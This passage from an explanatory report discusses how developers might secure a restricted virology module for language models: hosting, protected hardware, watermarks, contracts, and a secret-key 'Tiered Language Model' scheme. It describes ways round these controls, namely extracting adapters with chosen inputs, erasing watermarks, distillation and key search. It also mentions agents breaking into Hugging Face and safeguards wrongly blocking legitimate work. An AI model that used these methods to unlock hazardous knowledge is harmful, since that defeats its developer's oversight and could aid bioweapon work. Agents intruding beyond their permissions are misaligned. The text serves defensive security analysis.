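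A laboratory may not need to keep out the most capable states. A government that can defeat strong security can probably also hire virologists and train its own module from published papers, so stealing the file would only save it some time. People with little expertise would gain the most from a stolen module, and ordinary good security stops many of them. The exception is a module that contains unpublished results, which a state might want badly.

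This makes shipping to a few well-run institutions defensible, but the programme is only as secure as its least secure member. Laboratories that handle pathogens already have locked rooms and careful inventories, but these only partly protect a module. An inventory check can reveal a stolen vial, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so the laboratory may learn of the theft only when the module appears online.

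### Keeping the module on the developer's servers

Hosting the module is the simplest way to avoid this risk, because no outsider ever holds the file. It also lets the developer see how people use the module. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It could do this because it oversaw the system the model ran on, and it would have seen nothing if the same people had run the model on their own machines.

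OpenAI gave the same reason for hosting. It told VentureBeat that it offers outsiders its most capable models through an online interface to keep control of the weights.

Hosting can cause problems even for users whose rules allow it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* sets this case against a hosting provider's ability to monitor use, limit misuse and withdraw access. A hosted virology module could likewise block a laboratory's legitimate work during an outbreak, when the laboratory has the least time to wait for the developer to change a setting. The developer can reduce this risk by loosening the safeguards for vetted accounts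 in advance and offering an emergency contact, but the laboratory still depends on the developer.

### Running the module in protected hardware

As a compromise, the module could run at the laboratory on protected hardware that keeps the laboratory from reading it. The laboratory's questions would then stay on site. Some processors can keep a program and its data in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner can't normally inspect. The developer would encrypt the module and send the decryption key only after the processor had produced a signed report showing that it was running the approved software. If the key expired every month, the developer could withdraw access by not renewing it.

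If only the module runs inside the sealed area and the large base model runs on ordinary chips, the laboratory can still copy the module. An adapter multiplies each input $x$ by the matrix $BA$, and the laboratory can choose $x$ and read the result. An input with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere returns the first column of $BA$, a 1 in the second position returns the second column, and so on. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, 4,096 inputs reveal all of it. A GRAM module is harder to recover this way because its blocks aren't simple matrix products, but the laboratory could train a copy on their inputs and outputs.

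The sealed area therefore has to run the full model and release only finished answers, which requires AI chips with this protection built in. Protected chips generally resist software attacks better than physical ones, and a laboratory with the machine in its own building could open the case and connect instruments to the circuits. The experiments with GRAM, REX and AdapterSwap didn't use protected hardware, so no one has yet measured how well it would contain a module or how much it would slow the module down.

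### Marking each copy

A developer can give each laboratory a slightly different copy, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. Both leaks of weights involved some form of marking, but neither gives clear evidence that marking works. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked LLaMA files included a code identifying the person who had downloaded them, and that Meta had taken no visible action several days later. If the report is right, the code didn't deter the leaker. Mensch mentioned that Mistral's leaked file carried a watermark, and he knew that a customer's employee was responsible, but he didn't say whether he had learned this from the watermark.

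The way modules work makes some marks easy to erase. The order of the 640 neurons in a GRAM block makes no difference to its output, so a developer could give each laboratory a different order without affecting quality. A leaker who suspected this could shuffle the neurons again. Adapters have a similar weakness, because

$$BA = (BR)(R^{-1}A)$$

for any invertible matrix $R$ of the right size. A leaker can pick a random $R$ and change every number in both thin matrices while the adapter goes on working exactly as before.

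A mark that survives this has to change the product $BA$ itself, by amounts too small to affect the answers. Quantising the module, training it a little further or averaging copies from two laboratories might still weaken the mark. Casper and colleagues list tracing models after release as one of the field's open problems.

Even a perfect mark identifies only the laboratory whose copy leaked. It doesn't identify a hacker who stole the file, or the person in the laboratory who leaked it if everyone there uses the same copy. The source of a leak becomes harder to identify as more people gain access, according to a catalogue of AI risks quoted in PromptRiskDB's *Model weight leak*. Marking is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and gives each laboratory a reason to be careful.

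### Contracts

A contract can require a laboratory to keep the module on a computer with no internet connection, record who uses it, allow inspections and delete the file when the project ends. These terms make a careless leak less likely. The developer can enforce them against a laboratory that has a reputation to protect, but they don't bind a stranger who downloads the file later.

The LLaMA leak shows this limit, since Meta's terms restrained the people who were least likely to misuse the model. Researchers at Stanford had built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that follows instructions. *Runaway LLaMA* notes that they held back Alpaca's weights while they discussed the matter with Meta, even though LLaMA itself was already available to anyone. Damages are also a poor remedy for the worst outcomes, since no laboratory could pay for the harm from an engineered virus.

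### Copying knowledge through a vetted user's answers

A vetted user can copy much of a module's knowledge without access to its weights by asking it thousands of questions, saving the answers and training another model on them. This is distillation, done without the developer's consent. According to the security company HiddenLayer, the American government memorandum NSPM-11 names it as a threat.

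Hosting, protected hardware and marks on the weights don't prevent a user from copying a module's knowledge through its answers, because the answers have to reach the user. Hosting does let the developer slow the copying by limiting each user's tokens. If copying took as many tokens as the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, about 300 million, a user limited to 1 million a day would need 300 days. A shipped module has no such limit, so a user running 100 conversations at once, each producing 50 tokens per second, would have 300 million tokens in under 17 hours. The user could also record the probability the shipped module gives to every possible next token, which holds more information than the text alone. Copying could take far fewer than 300 million tokens in either case, since a good answer to a well-chosen question may teach more than a page of a research paper.

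To detect users who are copying a module's answers, a developer could look for accounts that work through a subject systematically instead of following a project. This will sometimes flag honest users, because a laboratory that screens thousands of viral proteins also asks thousands of similar questions. Copying the answers is worthwhile mainly when the module contains more than public papers, such as specialists' worked examples.

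### Tiered Language Models: a secret key instead of a module

In June 2026, El Feghali and colleagues proposed the Tiered Language Model (TLM), which has no separate file of weights to hand out. Its single set of published weights works in two arrangements. In the published order, the weights form an ordinary public model. A secret key lists which components to swap to form the full model. Each swap exchanges two attention heads or two MLP neurons from different layers. The swaps move about 5% of the weights without changing their values.

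In a TLM, the key is never part of the prompt. This differs from an older approach in which the model reveals restricted abilities only when the prompt contains a password. El Feghali and colleagues note that an attacker can use a small number of examples to fine-tune such a model to behave as if it had received the password.

A developer can't add a key to a finished model. Randomly rearranging 5% of the weights in the open-weight model Qwen3-8B lowered its MMLU score from 74.7% to 50.8%. Training therefore has to prepare the model for both arrangements of its weights from the start.

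It does so in two stages. In the first, the model pretrains on public text in both arrangements. Let $S$ be the 5% of weights that the key moves and $R$ the rest, and let $\ell_{\text{pub}}$ and $\ell_{\text{key}}$ be the prediction errors of the two arrangements. The gradients are

$$g_S = \nabla_S\,\ell_{\text{key}} \qquad\qquad g_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_R\,\ell_{\text{pub}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_R\,\ell_{\text{key}}$$

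The weights in $S$ learn only from the keyed arrangement, so they contribute little to the public one. The public model can reduce its error only through $R$, and it learns to depend less on $S$. The developer can therefore change $S$ later without damaging the public model.

In the second stage, the developer freezes $R$ and trains $S$ on the private text in the keyed arrangement. The loss also includes a penalty for changing the public model:

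$$\mathcal{L} = \ell_{\text{key}}(\text{private text}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{before}}\,\|\,p_{\text{now}}\big)$$

The KL term measures how much the public model's predictions on public text have changed since the first stage, and $\beta$ is 0.1. For a virology TLM, the private text would be the virology papers, and everything the model learned from them would go into the 5% of weights that the key rearranges.

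Training in both arrangements at every step would roughly double the compute needed for pretraining. Running the keyed arrangement only once every 20 steps cuts the extra compute to about 5% and hardly affects the results. In a separate comparison at 180 million weights, the public model needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

### What the key unlocked, and how well it held

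El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million weights, using harmless skills in place of dangerous ones. They taught the larger model Spanish from 4 billion tokens. Its loss on Spanish fell steadily in the keyed arrangement but didn't improve in the public one. Another test involved training on instructions and used AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to instructions. The keyed model's win rate rose from about 50% to over 85%, while the public model's dropped to about 15%.

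The most precise test used 400 invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The researchers wrote four sentences about each person and arranged them in all 24 possible orders, which made 9,600 short biographies. They trained the smaller model on these about 27 times, then gave it three sentences about a person and asked it to complete the fourth. The keyed model got every fact exactly right, and the public model got none.

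They then attacked the model in three ways. In the first, an attacker without the key had half of the biographies and fine-tuned the public model on them. The model soon learned the facts about those 200 people, but even after 100 passes it couldn't recall a single fact about the other 200. It did no better than a model that had never seen any of the biographies. By this measure, the knowledge is much better hidden than in REX's public model, which recovered much of its biology knowledge after training on harmless text.

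But the test may make the design look better than it is, because the facts are random. Knowing that one invented person is a doctor who swims doesn't help a model predict the next person's salary. Many facts in virology are connected, so learning half of the literature helps a model predict the other half, whether or not the model has hidden knowledge. An attacker could also train the public TLM on virology papers, as they could any other public model.

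The second attack assumes that someone has stolen part of the key. The researchers applied random subsets of the correct swaps, with 100 draws for each size. Recall stayed near zero until more than 90% of the key was in place, then rose steeply. This protects against a partial leak and prevents an attacker who guesses swaps from using recall to tell whether the guesses are getting closer. But the keyed arrangement is also good at ordinary English, so its loss on English text may fall gradually as more swaps are correct, and an attacker could use that as a guide instead. El Feghali and colleagues list a structured search for the key among the attacks they haven't tried.

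The third attack looks for traces in the weights. Private training tends to leave the MLP neurons in $S$ smaller than the others. A simple search for small components identified the members of $S$ with an F1 score of 0.54, where 1 would mean finding all of them with no false alarms. The researchers helped the search by supplying the number of components to look for and how the key groups them. The search didn't reveal which components to swap with each other, and the number of possible pairings is enormous. But it narrows the possibilities, and a better method might narrow them further.

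### How small the key is

If a model has $N$ components that could be swapped and a key contains $k$ swaps, the number of possible keys is

$$M(N,k) = \frac{N!}{(N-2k)!\;2^k\,k!}$$

With four components and one swap, this gives 6, the number of ways to choose a pair from four. Identifying one key out of $M$ takes $\log_2 M$ bits. El Feghali and colleagues count attention heads and MLP neurons separately and add the two results. They compare the total with a 1% adapter, which learned Spanish about as well as the 180M TLM did:

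| Base model | Key for 5% of the weights | 1% adapter | Adapter size ÷ key size (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **180M** | 5.85 KiB | 3 MiB | 560 |
| **650M** | 12.71 KiB | 11 MiB | 860 |
| **1B** | 16.7 KiB | 16 MiB | 1,000 |
| **100B** | 265.58 KiB | 1.9 GiB | 7,400 |
| **200B** | 539 KiB | 3.7 GiB | 7,100 |

The key sizes are theoretical minimums, and the researchers' own key files are larger. The rows for models above 650 million weights are also calculations, since nobody has trained those models as TLMs. These calculations assume that a 1% adapter and a 5% key would still perform equally well.

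A small key is easy to send, which makes leaks more likely. The key for a 100-billion-weight model is 265.58 KiB, small enough to email. It is also hard to hide from the people who use it, because the full model contains the same numbers as the published file in a different order. Anyone who can read the full model from the laboratory's computer can compare the two and work out the key.

### Are adapters worse?

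El Feghali and colleagues argue against distributing adapters. They say that withholding weights goes against the purpose of an open release and keeps outside researchers from studying the hidden part. They also consider it impractical to distribute large files securely as models grow and tiers are added. They add that a server handling many adapters has to load and schedule them, which complicates the system.

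The argument about distribution is weak for the handful of laboratories that would need a virology module, since sending each of them an encrypted 2-gigabyte file is routine. The argument about research is only partly convincing. Outsiders do get all the weights of a TLM, but without the key they can't run the full model or see how its parts fit together. The point about servers is fair, although software for running many adapters on one base model already exists. Switching keys also takes time, about 41 milliseconds for a model with 30 billion weights, because the current TLM program rewrites the affected weights each time. Serving public and keyed requests in the same batch would need new software.

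The greater difficulty is that a TLM puts restricted knowledge, such as virology, in every downloaded copy and relies on the key staying secret. A developer can instead keep an adapter on a server, so people who download the public model have nothing to unlock. All TLM users at one level share the same key, so a single leak unlocks every copy. As with a leaked adapter, publishing a new model with a new key does not secure the old copies.

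The lock also has to hold for as long as anyone keeps the file. If someone finds a better way to search for the key in five years, it will work on copies that people download today. Encryption faces the same problem, but cryptographers have tested the standard methods for decades, whereas El Feghali and colleagues say they have no cryptographic proof that their lock is secure. For hazardous knowledge, it is safer to keep the adapter on the developer's servers. A TLM makes more sense for a company that wants to sell extra features in an open-weight model, where a leak would only cost the company money.

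The key system is also less flexible than separate modules. The researchers built a 180M model with three keys and taught it German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. Each level kept what the lower levels had learned, and the public model barely changed. But a user at the third level also gets the first two. This suits an organisation with ranked security clearances, but not a virologist who needs virology and has no reason to have the cybersecurity knowledge on the level below.

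El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently from their two small ones and may leak in new ways. They mainly tested one key size and one way of choosing which components to swap. Their private skills were stand-ins for dangerous ones, because models this small can't do anything dangerous enough to test directly.
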